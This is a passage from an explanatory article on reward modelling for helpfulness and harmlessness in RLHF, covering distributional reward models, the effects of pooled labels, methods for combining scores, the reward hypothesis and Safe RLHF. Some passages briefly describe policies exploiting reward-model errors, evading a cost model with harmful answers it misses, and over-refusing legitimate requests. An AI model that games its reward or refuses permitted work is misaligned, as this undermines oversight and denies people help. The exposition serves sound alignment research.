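Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, converts the lead into a probability much as the sigmoid does. A second version assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores. In both versions, training adjusts the distributions to make the annotators' choices more probable.

Comparisons with other answers can reveal the spread, but a single pair can't, because a 60% win rate fits either a small lead with little variation or a large lead with a lot. In the example above, A loses 40% of the time even to the mediocre C, while B never loses to it. A wide distribution for A and a narrow one for B would fit that pattern.

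To measure how much hidden context a whole dataset contains, Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers:

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within answers)

They trained models on the helpfulness labels of HH-RLHF, on the harmlessness labels, and on both. When the models output a mean and standard deviation for each score, r² was 0.89 for helpfulness, 0.77 for harmlessness and 0.53 for the pooled data. When they output probabilities for separate scores, the values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions detected that the pooled data mixed two criteria, without being told which criterion each label used. But 0.53 is the value for pooled data in one version and for harmlessness data alone in the other, so a team can't conclude much from a single r². The team also needs the r² for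 a comparison dataset, measured with the same version of the model.

The researchers also tested the models on *jailbreaks*, prompts written to trick an assistant into giving harmful answers. The table shows how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one, and how often it agreed with annotators about helpfulness on ordinary prompts. In the "cautious" rows, each answer's score is the 1st percentile of its distribution instead of the mean.

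| Reward model | Training labels | Harmful answer scored higher | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Separate score probabilities | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

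Both new models did worse on jailbreaks than the standard pooled model until the researchers used the cautious score, so predicting a distribution did not help by itself. For the first version, that score is about μ − 2.33σ. An answer with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 scores −1.33, while an answer with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2 scores higher, at 0.03. The rule penalises every answer that divides annotators, including a joke that most readers enjoy and a few find flat. A wide distribution shows where to look for a conflict, but somebody still has to read the answers to find out whether annotators disagreed because of harm, taste or careless labelling.

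Later methods try to separate the criteria. *Mix- and MoE-DPO* (2025) assumes that the pooled comparisons came from several hidden reward functions, each with its own Bradley-Terry formula, and learns these functions along with weights that depend on the prompt. *PrefMoE* (2026) uses a similar mixture to score recorded behaviour when annotators may apply different criteria, then combines the results into one reward. Neither method needs a record of which objective each comparison reflects, but the learned functions are unlabelled, so a developer can't assume that one of them is "harmlessness".

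### What 54 reward models kept

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, directly measured the effect of pooling helpfulness and harmlessness data. They trained six small language models, three from OpenAI's GPT-2 family and three SmolLM2 models, separately on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, the harmlessness part, and both together. They trained each combination of model and data from three random starting points, which produced 54 reward models. They tested these on 17 helpfulness tasks and eight harmlessness tasks from three public benchmarks.

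Call a model trained on one objective a specialist. Tanwar and Atanasova define *behavioural retention* as:

retention = items that the pooled model and at least one specialist got right / items that at least one specialist got right

Average retention was 57% on the helpfulness tasks and 62% on the harmlessness tasks. The table shows percentage accuracy and retention on six of the tasks.

| Task | Helpfulness specialist | Harmlessness specialist | Pooled | Retention |
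|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (AlpacaEval Hard) | 95.6 | 15.9 | 94.2 | 96 |
| The same, with a tempting wrong answer (LLMBar Neighbor) | 23.5 | 74.3 | 21.4 | 24 |
| Mathematics | 39.8 | 35.1 | 40.1 | 54 |
| Refusing dangerous requests | 0.2 | 95.8 | 41.6 | 43 |
| Refusing harmful prompts (XSTest) | 11.5 | 98.7 | 86.1 | 86 |
| Answering safe prompts that sound alarming (XSTest) | 91.4 | 5.8 | 63.9 | 68 |

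Low retention doesn't always mean lost ability. Retention is measured over all the problems that either specialist solved, so full retention requires a pooled model to match whichever specialist is right on each one. In mathematics, the pooled models were slightly more accurate than either specialist, but retention was only 54% because the specialists solved different problems. If two specialists and a pooled model all guessed independently between two options, at least one specialist would be right on 75% of items, and the pooled model would be right on half of those, for a retention of 50%.

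Pooling even did better than the specialists on the two XSTest tasks. The helpfulness specialist preferred an answer to nearly every prompt and the harmlessness specialist preferred a refusal, so each averaged about 52% or less across the two tasks. The pooled models averaged 75% because they had learned to tell many harmful prompts from safe ones. A team that used two specialists would need a rule for combining them that did at least as well, and Tanwar and Atanasova did not test one.

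Better evidence of a loss comes from held-out HH-RLHF comparisons, where each model was tested on the kind of data it had trained on. The two specialists based on the smallest SmolLM2 model, with 135 million parameters, scored 70.3% and 70.6%, while the same model trained on pooled data scored 64.4%. Pooling lowered the 360-million version's score from about 72.5% to 68.5%, and the 1.7-billion version's from about 74% to 73.2%. The loss therefore shrank from about six points to one as the models grew. GPT-2 models did not show this pattern, losing roughly five, three and a half, and six points from smallest to largest. Three sizes in one family can't establish a trend, but they are a reason not to assume the same interference in reward models with 7 or 70 billion parameters.

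Pooled models also gave smaller score gaps between preferred and rejected answers, even on items they ranked correctly. The Bradley-Terry formula shows how this can happen. If 90% of helpfulness labels and 30% of harmlessness labels favour the same answer, separate models would score that answer 2.2 higher and 0.85 lower than the alternative. If the two kinds of label are pooled in equal numbers, 60% favour the answer, and a model trained on them would score it only 0.41 higher. Tanwar and Atanasova describe the smaller gaps as weaker calibration, but a small gap is accurate if the labels are split.

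Harmlessness training sometimes helped on helpfulness tasks. The harmlessness specialists did better on tests of factual accuracy, precise instructions and staying on topic. They also did better on all four sets of LLMBar questions designed to mislead a judge, in which one answer looks good but doesn't do what the user asked. Tanwar and Atanasova suggest that harmlessness training makes a model more robust to such deception. But on AlpacaEval, the harmlessness specialist chose the worse answer 84% of the time, so it may instead simply give low scores to confident, elaborate answers, which helps only when those answers are wrong.

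### Conflict inside the pooled models

Tanwar and Atanasova then looked for the cause inside the networks. A neuron is a unit that computes a number, its activation, from the text. For each specialist, they selected the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on its training objective and set those activations to zero, which is called *ablation*.

Ablating the harmlessness specialist's neurons lowered its accuracy on harmlessness tasks by 12 points on average. Ablating the helpfulness specialist's neurons lowered its accuracy on helpfulness tasks by 7 points and raised its accuracy on harmlessness tasks by about 5. The researchers conclude that the neurons promote one objective and often suppress the other. But general damage to the model could produce the same pattern. After ablation, the harmlessness specialist's accuracy fell from 99% to 71% on harmful XSTest prompts and rose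 from 6% to 33% on safe ones. Both scores moved towards 50%, which is what guessing would produce. The neurons clearly affect the scores, but the gains don't prove that they had been suppressing the other objective.

The two specialists' sets of selected neurons overlapped by about 50%, measured as shared neurons divided by all neurons in either set. Randomly selecting the same number of neurons per layer gave an overlap of 30%. In the pooled models, ablating the shared neurons lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. Ablating neurons found in only one specialist's set lowered it by at most 1.2 points. The shared group is about twice as large as either single-specialist group, which explains some but not all of the difference.

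Tanwar and Atanasova tested whether shared neurons carry features that both objectives use or different information for each. They copied the activations of these neurons into the pooled model, once from the helpfulness specialist and once from the harmlessness specialist. A task scored +1 if both copies moved accuracy in the same direction, −1 if they moved it in opposite directions, and 0 if neither had an effect. Harmlessness tasks averaged −0.50, compared with +0.375 for random neurons. Helpfulness tasks averaged −0.04, compared with +0.09. The two specialists' activations therefore seem to have opposite effects on accuracy in harmlessness tasks, while the average for helpfulness tasks is close to zero.

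*Pragma-VL* (2026) also supports giving objectives their own outputs. It compared three reward models for training an assistant that handles images and text. One had parallel heads, one fed separate helpfulness and harmlessness scores into a final head, and one had a single head. The assistant improved most with the parallel heads and only marginally with the second design. With the single head, its scores fell far below their starting point because it learned to give the same templated refusals to harmful and legitimate requests.

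### Whether strong reward models face a trade-off

*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng et al., 2024) compared 19 reward models, including general-purpose language models used as judges. The benchmark has more than 18,000 pairs of answers to real users' prompts, covering 37 situations that call for help and 12 that involve harm. GPT-4 scored the answers, and its preferences matched people's on 75% of sampled helpfulness pairs and 78% of harmlessness pairs. Among the ten best models, helpfulness and harmlessness rankings had a correlation of −0.57. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, ranked first on helpfulness, but on harmlessness it picked the best of several answers only 52% of the time, compared with 68% for GPT-4o.

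Looking only at the overall top ten models probably exaggerates this trade-off. A model that is weak on one objective can reach the top ten only by being strong on the other, which pushes the correlation down. Across all 19 models, the rank correlation between average scores on the two objectives is about +0.7, so models that score higher on one generally score higher on the other. Some judges also returned neutral verdicts on harmful prompts because of their own safety policies, which lowered their harmlessness scores for a reason unrelated to competing objectives.

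Researchers still use the benchmark, for example in *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), but the correlation describes models from 2024. Two newer studies show uneven ability but don't repeat that analysis. In *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), the judge Rubric-RM-8B picked the best of four answers 85% of the time on RewardBench 2's test of staying on topic, and 37% on its safety test. *Reward Auditor* (2025) altered benchmark items to test whether reward models' judgements held up, and found serious weaknesses on safety questions in nearly all of the models. Neither result shows that improving a model's judgement of helpfulness makes its judgement of safety worse.

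### Scoring attributes and then mixing them

A model with several heads can learn to score named attributes, leaving a later step to weight them. ArmoRM, described in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), first learns to predict a rating for each attribute. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that it has 19 attributes, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A second network, the *gate*, takes only the prompt as input and assigns a weight to each attribute. The developers train the gate on ordinary comparisons while keeping the rest of the model fixed. They also subtract a penalty based on the verbosity score from the other attributes' scores, because long answers tend to get higher ratings on all attributes.

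A gate can weight the same scores differently in different situations. Suppose answer A scores 4 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, and answer B scores 2 for both. For a question about a wine stain, the gate might weight helpfulness at 0.9 and safety at 0.1, so A wins by 3.7 to 2. For a question about painkillers, it might use weights of 0.3 and 0.7, so B wins by 2 to 1.9. A developer can inspect both the scores and the weights, which a pooled model doesn't provide. But the gate learns its weights from overall verdicts, so hidden context can still distort them.

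Including safety as an attribute doesn't guarantee that a reward model judges it well. ArmoRM led the original RewardBench when the model was released, but it ranked 11th overall in Zhou and colleagues' comparison, where it did better on helpfulness than on harmlessness. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024) extends ArmoRM's design by predicting a distribution for each attribute and then mixing the distributions. This would show disagreement about safety separately from disagreement about style.

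A more recent model, SMORM, learns attributes and overall preferences together. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, gave it one head for overall preference and another for attribute ratings. Training minimises the sum of two errors:

total loss = Bradley-Terry loss on comparisons + squared error on attribute ratings

The two datasets don't need to contain the same answers, so a team can combine a large set of comparisons with a small set of ratings. Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer2, which has about 20,000 rated answers. The shared network learns to distinguish kinds of quality by training on the ratings, and learns which answers people prefer overall by training on the comparisons.

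Both heads scored higher than models trained on only one kind of data. With a two-billion-parameter base model and 40,000 comparisons, the preference head scored 71.0% on RewardBench, versus 64.2% for a model trained on comparisons alone. With a seven-billion-parameter base, the average of the attribute scores reached 79.9%, versus 66.0% for a model trained on ratings alone. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model detects small errors regardless of style, the attribute average scored 64.4% and the ratings-only model scored 52.0%.

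Zhang and colleagues also added a gate like ArmoRM's. With this gate, their eight-billion-parameter model matched ArmoRM's RewardBench score of 90.4%, using 20,000 rated answers where ArmoRM used 585,400. Their model started from a newer version of Llama, so the training method may not fully explain the result. They report that their seven-billion-parameter model beat a 70-billion-parameter one, but only by 89.0% to 88.8%, and the smaller model had also trained on 40,000 extra comparisons.

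The team compared SMORM with a pair of separately trained models, one for overall preference and one for attributes, and combined the pair's scores. When the team trained a policy against the pair, a larger reward model used as a judge gave the policy steadily higher scores. But when the pair was used to pick the best of up to 405 answers, it chose worse answers than the preference model alone, because the weaker attribute model made the combined score less accurate. SMORM's preference head did better than the pair in both tests, even without the attribute head.

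Zhang and colleagues explain this with a proof that a high preference score guarantees a minimum average attribute score:

average attribute score ≥ c × preference score − ε

Here c and ε are constants that depend on the data. The guarantee covers only the average, so an answer with a wrong dose could still do well by scoring high for coherence and detail. The average also includes verbosity, which isn't always desirable. The proof also assumes that attribute ratings and overall preference tend to rise together. This is plausible for HelpSteer2, which has no rating for harmlessness. In the HH-RLHF labels that Tanwar and Atanasova pooled, helpfulness and harmlessness often favour opposite answers, and nobody has shown that SMORM's gains would hold for those labels.

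## Combining several scores into one reward

A team with separate reward models, or separate heads, has several scores for each output and needs one number to train on. The usual solution is a *weighted sum*:

reward = w₁ × score₁ + w₂ × score₂ + …

The weights look like a statement of priorities. They mean little until the scores share a scale.

### When equal weights are unequal

Suppose that helpfulness scores have a standard deviation of 10 across typical answers, safety scores have a standard deviation of 1, and both weights are 1. Improving an answer's helpfulness by one standard deviation then raises its reward by 10 points, while improving its safety by one standard deviation raises it by only 1. If the two scores are uncorrelated, helpfulness accounts for 99% of the variance in the reward.

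Bradley-Terry scores share a unit, but they reflect how much annotators agree rather than how important the objective is. If annotators pick the better-spelled answer 95% of the time and the answer with the safer dose 62% of the time, the fitted score gaps are 2.9 and 0.5. With equal weights, spelling would count six times as much as the dose because it is easier to judge.

Dividing each score by its standard deviation gives the scores the same spread, but the result depends on which outputs the team measures. As training makes nearly every answer safe, the safety scores vary less. Recomputing their standard deviation would then enlarge trivial differences between safe answers. Rescaling can also magnify a judge's errors, as Fan and colleagues found with rubrics.

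Another approach is to give each score a fixed range and choose the weight by looking at extreme cases. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) does this for agents that search for information before answering. One score, F1, measures how well the agent's answer matches the correct one, and the other measures progress in finding the right material. Both run from 0 to 1:

reward = F1 + 0.25 × retrieval progress

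Good searching can add at most 0.25, so a fully correct answer always outranks one with an F1 of 0. But when the F1 scores are closer, the less accurate answer can rank higher. For example, an answer with an F1 of 0.5 and perfect retrieval earns 0.75, which beats an answer with an F1 of 0.7 and no retrieval progress. To see how often such reversals happened, the researchers recalculated the rewards of 3,840 saved attempts with several weights. Any team can run this test on saved outputs before training.

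### What a weighted sum can't choose

Even with a common scale, some outputs never win. Imagine three answers to the painkiller question. One gives only the dose and scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety. Another gives only warnings and scores 0 and 1. A short answer with a bit of both scores 0.4 and 0.4. If helpfulness has weight w and safety has weight 1 − w, the totals are:

| Answer | Helpfulness, safety | Weighted sum |
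|---|---|---|
| Dose only | (1, 0) | w |
| Warnings only | (0, 1) | 1 − w |
| Some of both | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 |

If the reward is a weighted sum of two scores, with weights w and 1 − w between 0 and 1, an answer that scores (1, 0) gets a reward of w and one that scores (0, 1) gets 1 − w. At least one of these rewards is always 0.5 or more, so a short answer that scores below 0.5 on both objectives never ranks first. If the short answer scored 0.6 on both, it would rank first for any w between 0.4 and 0.6. On a graph of the two scores, no weights select a point below the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1).

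Alternating between objectives is reasonable for some tasks, where the average is what matters. A traffic controller can't give both roads a green light, so it alternates, and a driver who waits at one junction gets through the next. But someone who asks about painkillers gets one answer. A policy that gives the dose half the time and the warnings half the time averages 0.5 on each objective, which is better than 0.4 on each. Yet half of these users would receive a dose without a warning, and the others a warning without a dose, and neither group benefits from the other's answers.

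Using the lower of an answer's two scores as its reward solves the problem. The three answers then earn 0, 0 and 0.4. Each answer still gets a single number, so the problem here comes from adding the scores rather than from having a single reward.

### Can one number express every goal?

Researchers have disagreed about whether using a single reward is itself a limitation. In *Reward is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities could all serve the maximisation of reward. They treated reward as one number and argued that it can represent weighted combinations of objectives, as well as attitudes to risk. In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues objected that weighted combinations miss some of the best compromises, as in the example above, and that no single number can represent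 a strict order of priority.

Whether a weighted sum can reproduce a strict priority depends on how finely the scores are measured. If annotators rate safety and helpfulness in whole points from 0 to 4, the formula 5 × safety + helpfulness gives safety strict priority, because one point of safety outweighs the largest possible difference in helpfulness. If the scores are continuous, two responses can differ arbitrarily little in safety, so no finite weight guarantees that the safer one gets the higher reward.

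Vamplew and colleagues also argue that an agent that learns about each objective separately can adapt almost at once when priorities change, whereas an agent that has seen only the total lacks the information to do so. This argument is strong, and it also favours separate judgements over overall verdicts. Their biological argument is weaker. Animals have distinct drives, such as hunger and pain, that work on different timescales, which shows that separate drives are useful. But Vamplew and colleagues accept that evolution selects only for reproductive fitness, so the example does not show that a single measure of success could never produce such drives.

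#### The conditions for a single reward

The formal version of the question concerns the *reward hypothesis*, which Sutton stated in 2004. It holds that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of one number received over time. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) found tasks for which no such reward exists if the reward can depend only on the current situation, along with efficient algorithms for telling which tasks these are. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, then worked out what a goal must be like for the hypothesis to hold. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. A suitable reward exists if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

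| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two options, one is better or they are equally good |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C |
| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same chance of C doesn't change which is better |
| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B |
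| Temporal indifference | Putting the same event before two histories multiplies the difference between them by a factor that depends only on that event |

Completeness alone rules out some views about values. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis must reject the idea that some goods are incomparable, or have no common measure. If a designer thinks that honesty and kindness sometimes can't be ranked against each other, no reward will represent her view.

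A limit on average harm can violate independence. Suppose a policy should be as helpful as possible while keeping an average safety score of at least 0. Option A scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety. Option B scores 3 and −1, so it breaks the limit and A is preferred. Now mix each equally with option C, which scores 0 for helpfulness and +1 for safety. The mixture with A averages 0.5 on both scores. The mixture with B averages 1.5 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so it meets the limit, is more helpful, and is now preferred. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example and show that such limits can also violate continuity.

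Strict priority also violates continuity. Suppose A and B are equally safe, A is more helpful, and C is slightly less safe. Continuity requires some gamble between A and C to be exactly as good as B. But any chance of C, however small, makes the gamble less safe on average than B and therefore worse, and with no chance of C the gamble is just A, which is better than B.

A single reward can sometimes express an attitude to risk. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between receiving 0 and 1. If it dislikes variation in the total strongly enough, it should choose the number it did not receive at first. A reward that ignores the past can't teach this, but including the first result in the agent's description of its situation solves the problem.

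#### Ranking policies by their averages

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider rules that rank policies by their average totals on several rewards, one for each objective. They prove that if any single reward ranks all policies in the same order as such a rule, then some weighted sum of the original rewards does too. Apart from trivial cases, a single reward therefore cannot express strict priority among objectives, maximising the lowest average total, counting how many targets a policy meets, or maximising one average total subject to a limit on another. A limit is trivial if every policy meets it or no policy exceeds it.

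The proof requires the single reward to rank every policy correctly. If the reward only had to make one chosen policy the best, a suitable reward would exist for any policy that always takes the same action in the same situation. Skalse and Abate prefer the stricter requirement because training seldom finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the policies that training does find.

Skalse and Abate's second result is about risk. Many people would prefer a certain reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, even though the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model this caution by applying a curve to the total reward, so that each extra point adds less than the one before. Skalse and Abate prove that no reward given step by step can reproduce the curved total for every conceivable sequence of events, if each step of delay cuts a reward's value by at most half. This contradicts the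 claim by Silver and his co-authors that a single reward can represent risk-averse goals in general.

But Skalse and Abate note that the proof doesn't apply if the environment branches like a tree and no further reward follows the end of a branch. This exception covers most chatbot training, since each word added to an answer leads to a text that no other series of choices could have produced, and the reward model scores the finished text. Developers can therefore apply any function to that score.

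No single fixed reward can rank all policies by strict priority among objectives or by a limit on average harm. Skalse and Abate point out that reinforcement learning can still pursue such goals with specialised algorithms, for example by changing the weights on the scores during training.

### One pair of answers under different rules

*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a weighted sum fails to separate two answers. Each is compared with a reference answer on two objectives, here helpfulness and safety. The balanced answer beats the reference 90% of the time on both objectives, while the lopsided answer wins 99% of the time on helpfulness but only 45% on safety. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the balanced answer leads the reference by 2.2 on each objective, and the lopsided answer leads by 4.6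 on helpfulness and trails by 0.2 on safety, so with equal weights both total 4.4.

In the table, h and s are the leads in helpfulness and safety:

| Rule | Reward | Balanced answer | Lopsided answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | h + s | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Saturating curve | log sigmoid(h) + log sigmoid(s) | −0.21 | −0.81 |
| Safety threshold at 0 | s if s is below 0, otherwise h | 2.2 | −0.2 |
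| Harm constraint, multiplier at 0.5 | h + 0.5s | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| Harm constraint, multiplier at 2 | h + 2s | 6.6 | 4.2 |

#### A curve that flattens

The *saturating curve* rewards improvement up to about the level of the reference and very little beyond it. Its formula comes from probability, since the sigmoid of an answer's lead on an objective is its chance of beating the reference on that objective. If the judgements on the two objectives are independent, the chance of winning on both is the product, which is 0.81 for the balanced answer and 0.45 for the lopsided one. The logarithm turns the product into a sum. It also suits training with a KL penalty. With a KL weight of 1, the ideal policy multiplies each answer's original probability by the exponential of its reward, so the balanced answer's probability relative to the lopsided one's rises by a factor of 0.81/0.45, or 1.8.

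The curve also limits how much the policy can gain by exploiting errors in the reward model. Raising an answer's chance of beating the reference from 99% to 99.9% makes it ten times as likely under the raw score but only 1.01 times as likely under the curve. A reward model probably can't distinguish those two chances reliably, so a tenfold change would mostly amplify noise.

Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and compared the curve with the best of nine weighted sums. At every distance from the starting model, the policy trained with the curve more often produced answers that beat the starting model's median on both objectives. The curve also did better when the researchers used the rewards only to pick the best of up to 191 answers, so the gain didn't come just from more stable training. In tests on one objective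 at a time, the curve reduced two habits that reward models tend to score highly, writing lists and telling people to see a professional.

The combined test somewhat favours the curve, because it counts an answer as a success only if it is good on both objectives, and the researchers derived the curve from that same goal. A developer who would accept a slightly less safe answer for a large gain in helpfulness might still prefer the weighted sum.

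The curve doesn't need weights, but it needs a reference for each prompt and objective, and choosing references involves the same decisions as choosing weights. With a higher reference for helpfulness, the policy must become more helpful before the reward flattens. For harmlessness alone, Wang and colleagues used a stock refusal as the reference, and for helpfulness alone, they used a score that 15% of the starting model's answers exceeded. Setting the reference to zero for every prompt did worse than using the raw score, because a Bradley-Terry score has no fixed zero.

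The scale of the leads also affects which answer wins. If the three painkiller answers from earlier have leads of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4), the extremes get −1.01 and the compromise gets −1.03. The compromise still loses because the curve is almost straight over such small differences. If every lead were ten times as large, the compromise would win, with −0.04 against −0.69 for the extremes.

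The assumption of independence can fail too. For example, a wrong dose makes an answer both unhelpful and dangerous. If each judgement has a 50% chance of being favourable and both depend only on the dose, the chance that both are favourable is 50%, but the formula gives 25%.

#### A threshold

With a *threshold*, the safety score determines the reward only when it falls below a set level. Meta used a rule of this kind for the Llama 2 chat models. *Llama 2* (2023) describes training separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the two sometimes trade off. The separation was incomplete, since a tenth of the safety model's data were helpfulness comparisons.

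A threshold suits a team that doesn't want safety beyond a sufficient level to make up for a poor answer. But the reward jumps at the threshold. If the lopsided answer's safety score rose from −0.2 to +0.1, its reward would rise from −0.2 to 4.6, so a small error in the safety model could determine the outcome. The rule can also rank an unsafe answer above a safe one. A polite refusal with a safety score of 3 and a helpfulness score of −1 earns −1, less than the lopsided answer's −0.2. Subtracting a large constant from the reward of every answer below the threshold prevents this. A related rule, the conditioned reward, counts one objective only after another has reached its threshold.

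Grading the penalty avoids the jump. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) penalises unsafe outputs in proportion to their severity and rewards both direct help and indirect help, such as pointing the user to a safer option. GPT-5, which OpenAI trained this way, was safer and more helpful than the earlier model o3 on requests whose answers could serve both harmless and harmful purposes, and its remaining failures were less severe. The two models differ in many other respects, so OpenAI's controlled experiments, which found the same pattern, are better evidence.

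### Letting a harm limit set the weight

A team can set a constraint on how much harm to allow, instead of deciding how many points of helpfulness a point of harm is worth. An algorithm then adjusts the weight on harm until the policy stays within the limit. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Peking University, applied this method to language models.

Their annotators labeled helpfulness and safety separately, as in PKU-SafeRLHF, and the team fitted a model to each set of labels. They trained the safety model, called the *cost model*, on harmlessness rankings and on labels marking each answer as safe or unsafe, so that harmful answers get a positive cost and safe ones a negative cost. Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero, so a limit on cost would be arbitrary without the safe/unsafe labels.

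Dai and colleagues first wrote the limit as a rule that no answer may have a positive cost. They considered this too hard to guarantee for every possible answer and replaced it with an average:

maximise average helpfulness, subject to average cost ≤ limit

The policy trains on a reward that includes a multiplier m:

reward = helpfulness − m × cost

After each training step, the algorithm compares a running average of the cost with the limit and updates the multiplier:

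ln m(new) = ln m(old) + α × m(old) × (average cost − limit)

Suppose the limit is −3, α is 0.04 and m is 1. If the average cost is −1, it exceeds the limit by 2, so ln m rises by 0.08 and m becomes 1.08. If the policy keeps breaking the limit, m keeps rising in ever larger steps. If the average cost then drops to −5, m falls and helpfulness again counts for more in the reward. For the pair of answers in the table above, the balanced one gets the higher reward only when m is above 1.

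The algorithm also divides the update by 1 + m, so raising the multiplier m shifts the balance toward cost without enlarging the training step. Helpfulness and cost each contribute half at m = 1, and cost contributes 80% at m = 4.

#### Results against fixed weights

The team started with Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, and ran three rounds of data collection and training. On test prompts, most of which involved safety, human annotators marked 53.08% of Alpaca's answers as harmful and 2.45% of the final model's. Based on human evaluations, the final model's Elo rating was 364 points higher than Alpaca's for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness, which corresponds to beating Alpaca in about 89% and 80% of comparisons. The multiplier doesn't account for all of this improvement, because the team also collected new labels in every round and, from the second round, added prompts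 that researchers had written to provoke harmful answers.

A separate experiment compared the adaptive multiplier with seven fixed values, with GPT-4 as the judge:

| Fixed multiplier | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.01 or 0.5 | Too much weight on helpfulness, at the expense of harmlessness |
| 1 or 2 | Better balance, but smaller improvements than Safe RLHF |
| 5, 10 or 100 | Too much weight on harmlessness, at the expense of helpfulness |

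It isn't obvious why every fixed value did worse. If the adaptive multiplier settled at, say, 1.4, then a policy trained with 1.4 throughout should in principle end up in the same place, because both would be solving the same problem. This doesn't contradict the proof by Skalse and Abate, since a weighted sum and a constraint can have the same best policy but rank the other policies differently. Perhaps the right value lay between the ones the team tried, or perhaps changing the multiplier during training helps the policy learn. Training with the multiplier fixed at the value where it settled would help distinguish these explanations. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty instead of an adaptive one.

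The clearer advantage of a limit is practical, because a team knows what "average cost no higher than −3" means before training starts but has to try a weight of 1.4 to find out what it does. Choosing the limit still requires judgement, and Dai and colleagues changed theirs from 0 in the first round to −3 in the next two.

The Safe RLHF paper also reports on a policy trained on overall verdicts on the first-round answers. This policy became noticeably more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF. Annotators agreed on 69% of helpfulness judgements and 67% of safety judgements, compared with 62% of overall verdicts. The advantage of Safe RLHF over ordinary training may therefore come partly from better labels.

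#### What an average allows

A policy can meet the limit and still give harmful answers. Suppose 90 out of 100 answers have a cost of −5 and ten have a cost of +15:

average cost = (90 × −5 + 10 × 15) / 100 = −3

The policy meets a limit of −3 although one answer in ten is seriously harmful. It could do more harm and still meet the limit if it lowered the cost of answers that are already safe, for instance by adding warnings to a soup recipe.

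Counting only positive costs removes this loophole. In the example, the average of max(cost, 0) is 1.5, and making the safe answers more cautious cannot reduce it. This fits the definition in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024), which counts a prompt-answer pair as safe only if its own cost is zero or less.

Other researchers have kept the basic design and changed the constraint. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee that the trained model will meet its limit, and proposes a version that should meet it with high probability. Another method, RAD, constrains the distribution of costs instead of their average, according to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026). That paper's own method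 leaves the model unchanged and makes the trade-off when the model generates an answer. SafeDPO pursues the constrained goal through supervised learning instead of reinforcement learning. The original multiplier is also still used, for example in *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), for models that handle images and text.

Every version that relies on a cost model inherits its mistakes. In the final round of Safe RLHF, the cost model correctly classified answers as safe or unsafe 86% of the time, so a policy could stay within the limit by finding harmful answers that the cost model scored as safe. Dai and colleagues therefore also recommend checks before and after the policy generates an answer.

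### Matching the rule to the priority

The choice of rule depends on which objectives a team will trade off against each other, and on whether its priority applies to each answer or to the policy's average across answers.

| Priority | Suitable rule | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A gain on one objective can make up for a loss on another at a fixed rate | Weighted sum | Whether the scores share a scale |
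| Every objective should be good enough, and excellence on one adds little | Sum of log-sigmoid scores | The reference answers, and whether one fault affects several scores |
| The worst score matters most | Lowest score | Whether the scores share a scale |
| The safer of two answers should always win | Safety in whole points, with a weight larger than the full range of helpfulness | Whether one point of safety is a difference worth acting on |
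| Safety matters most when an answer is unsafe | Threshold or graded penalty | Whether unsafe answers can outrank safe refusals |
| Average harm must stay within a limit | Constraint with an adaptive multiplier | How harmful the worst answers are |
| No answer may exceed a limit on harm | Penalty on positive costs only, plus a check on each answer before the user sees it | Harmful answers that the cost model misses |

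## How objectives compete while the model is trained

A reward can rank answers exactly as a team wants and still produce a poor policy. Reinforcement learning changes the policy in many small steps, and the policy may improve too little on one objective even if that objective's weight is right. Steps that improve another objective may undo progress on the first, or the other objective may be easier to learn. The algorithm may also treat an answer that meets two objectives the same as an answer that meets only one.

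### Stock answers to sensitive questions

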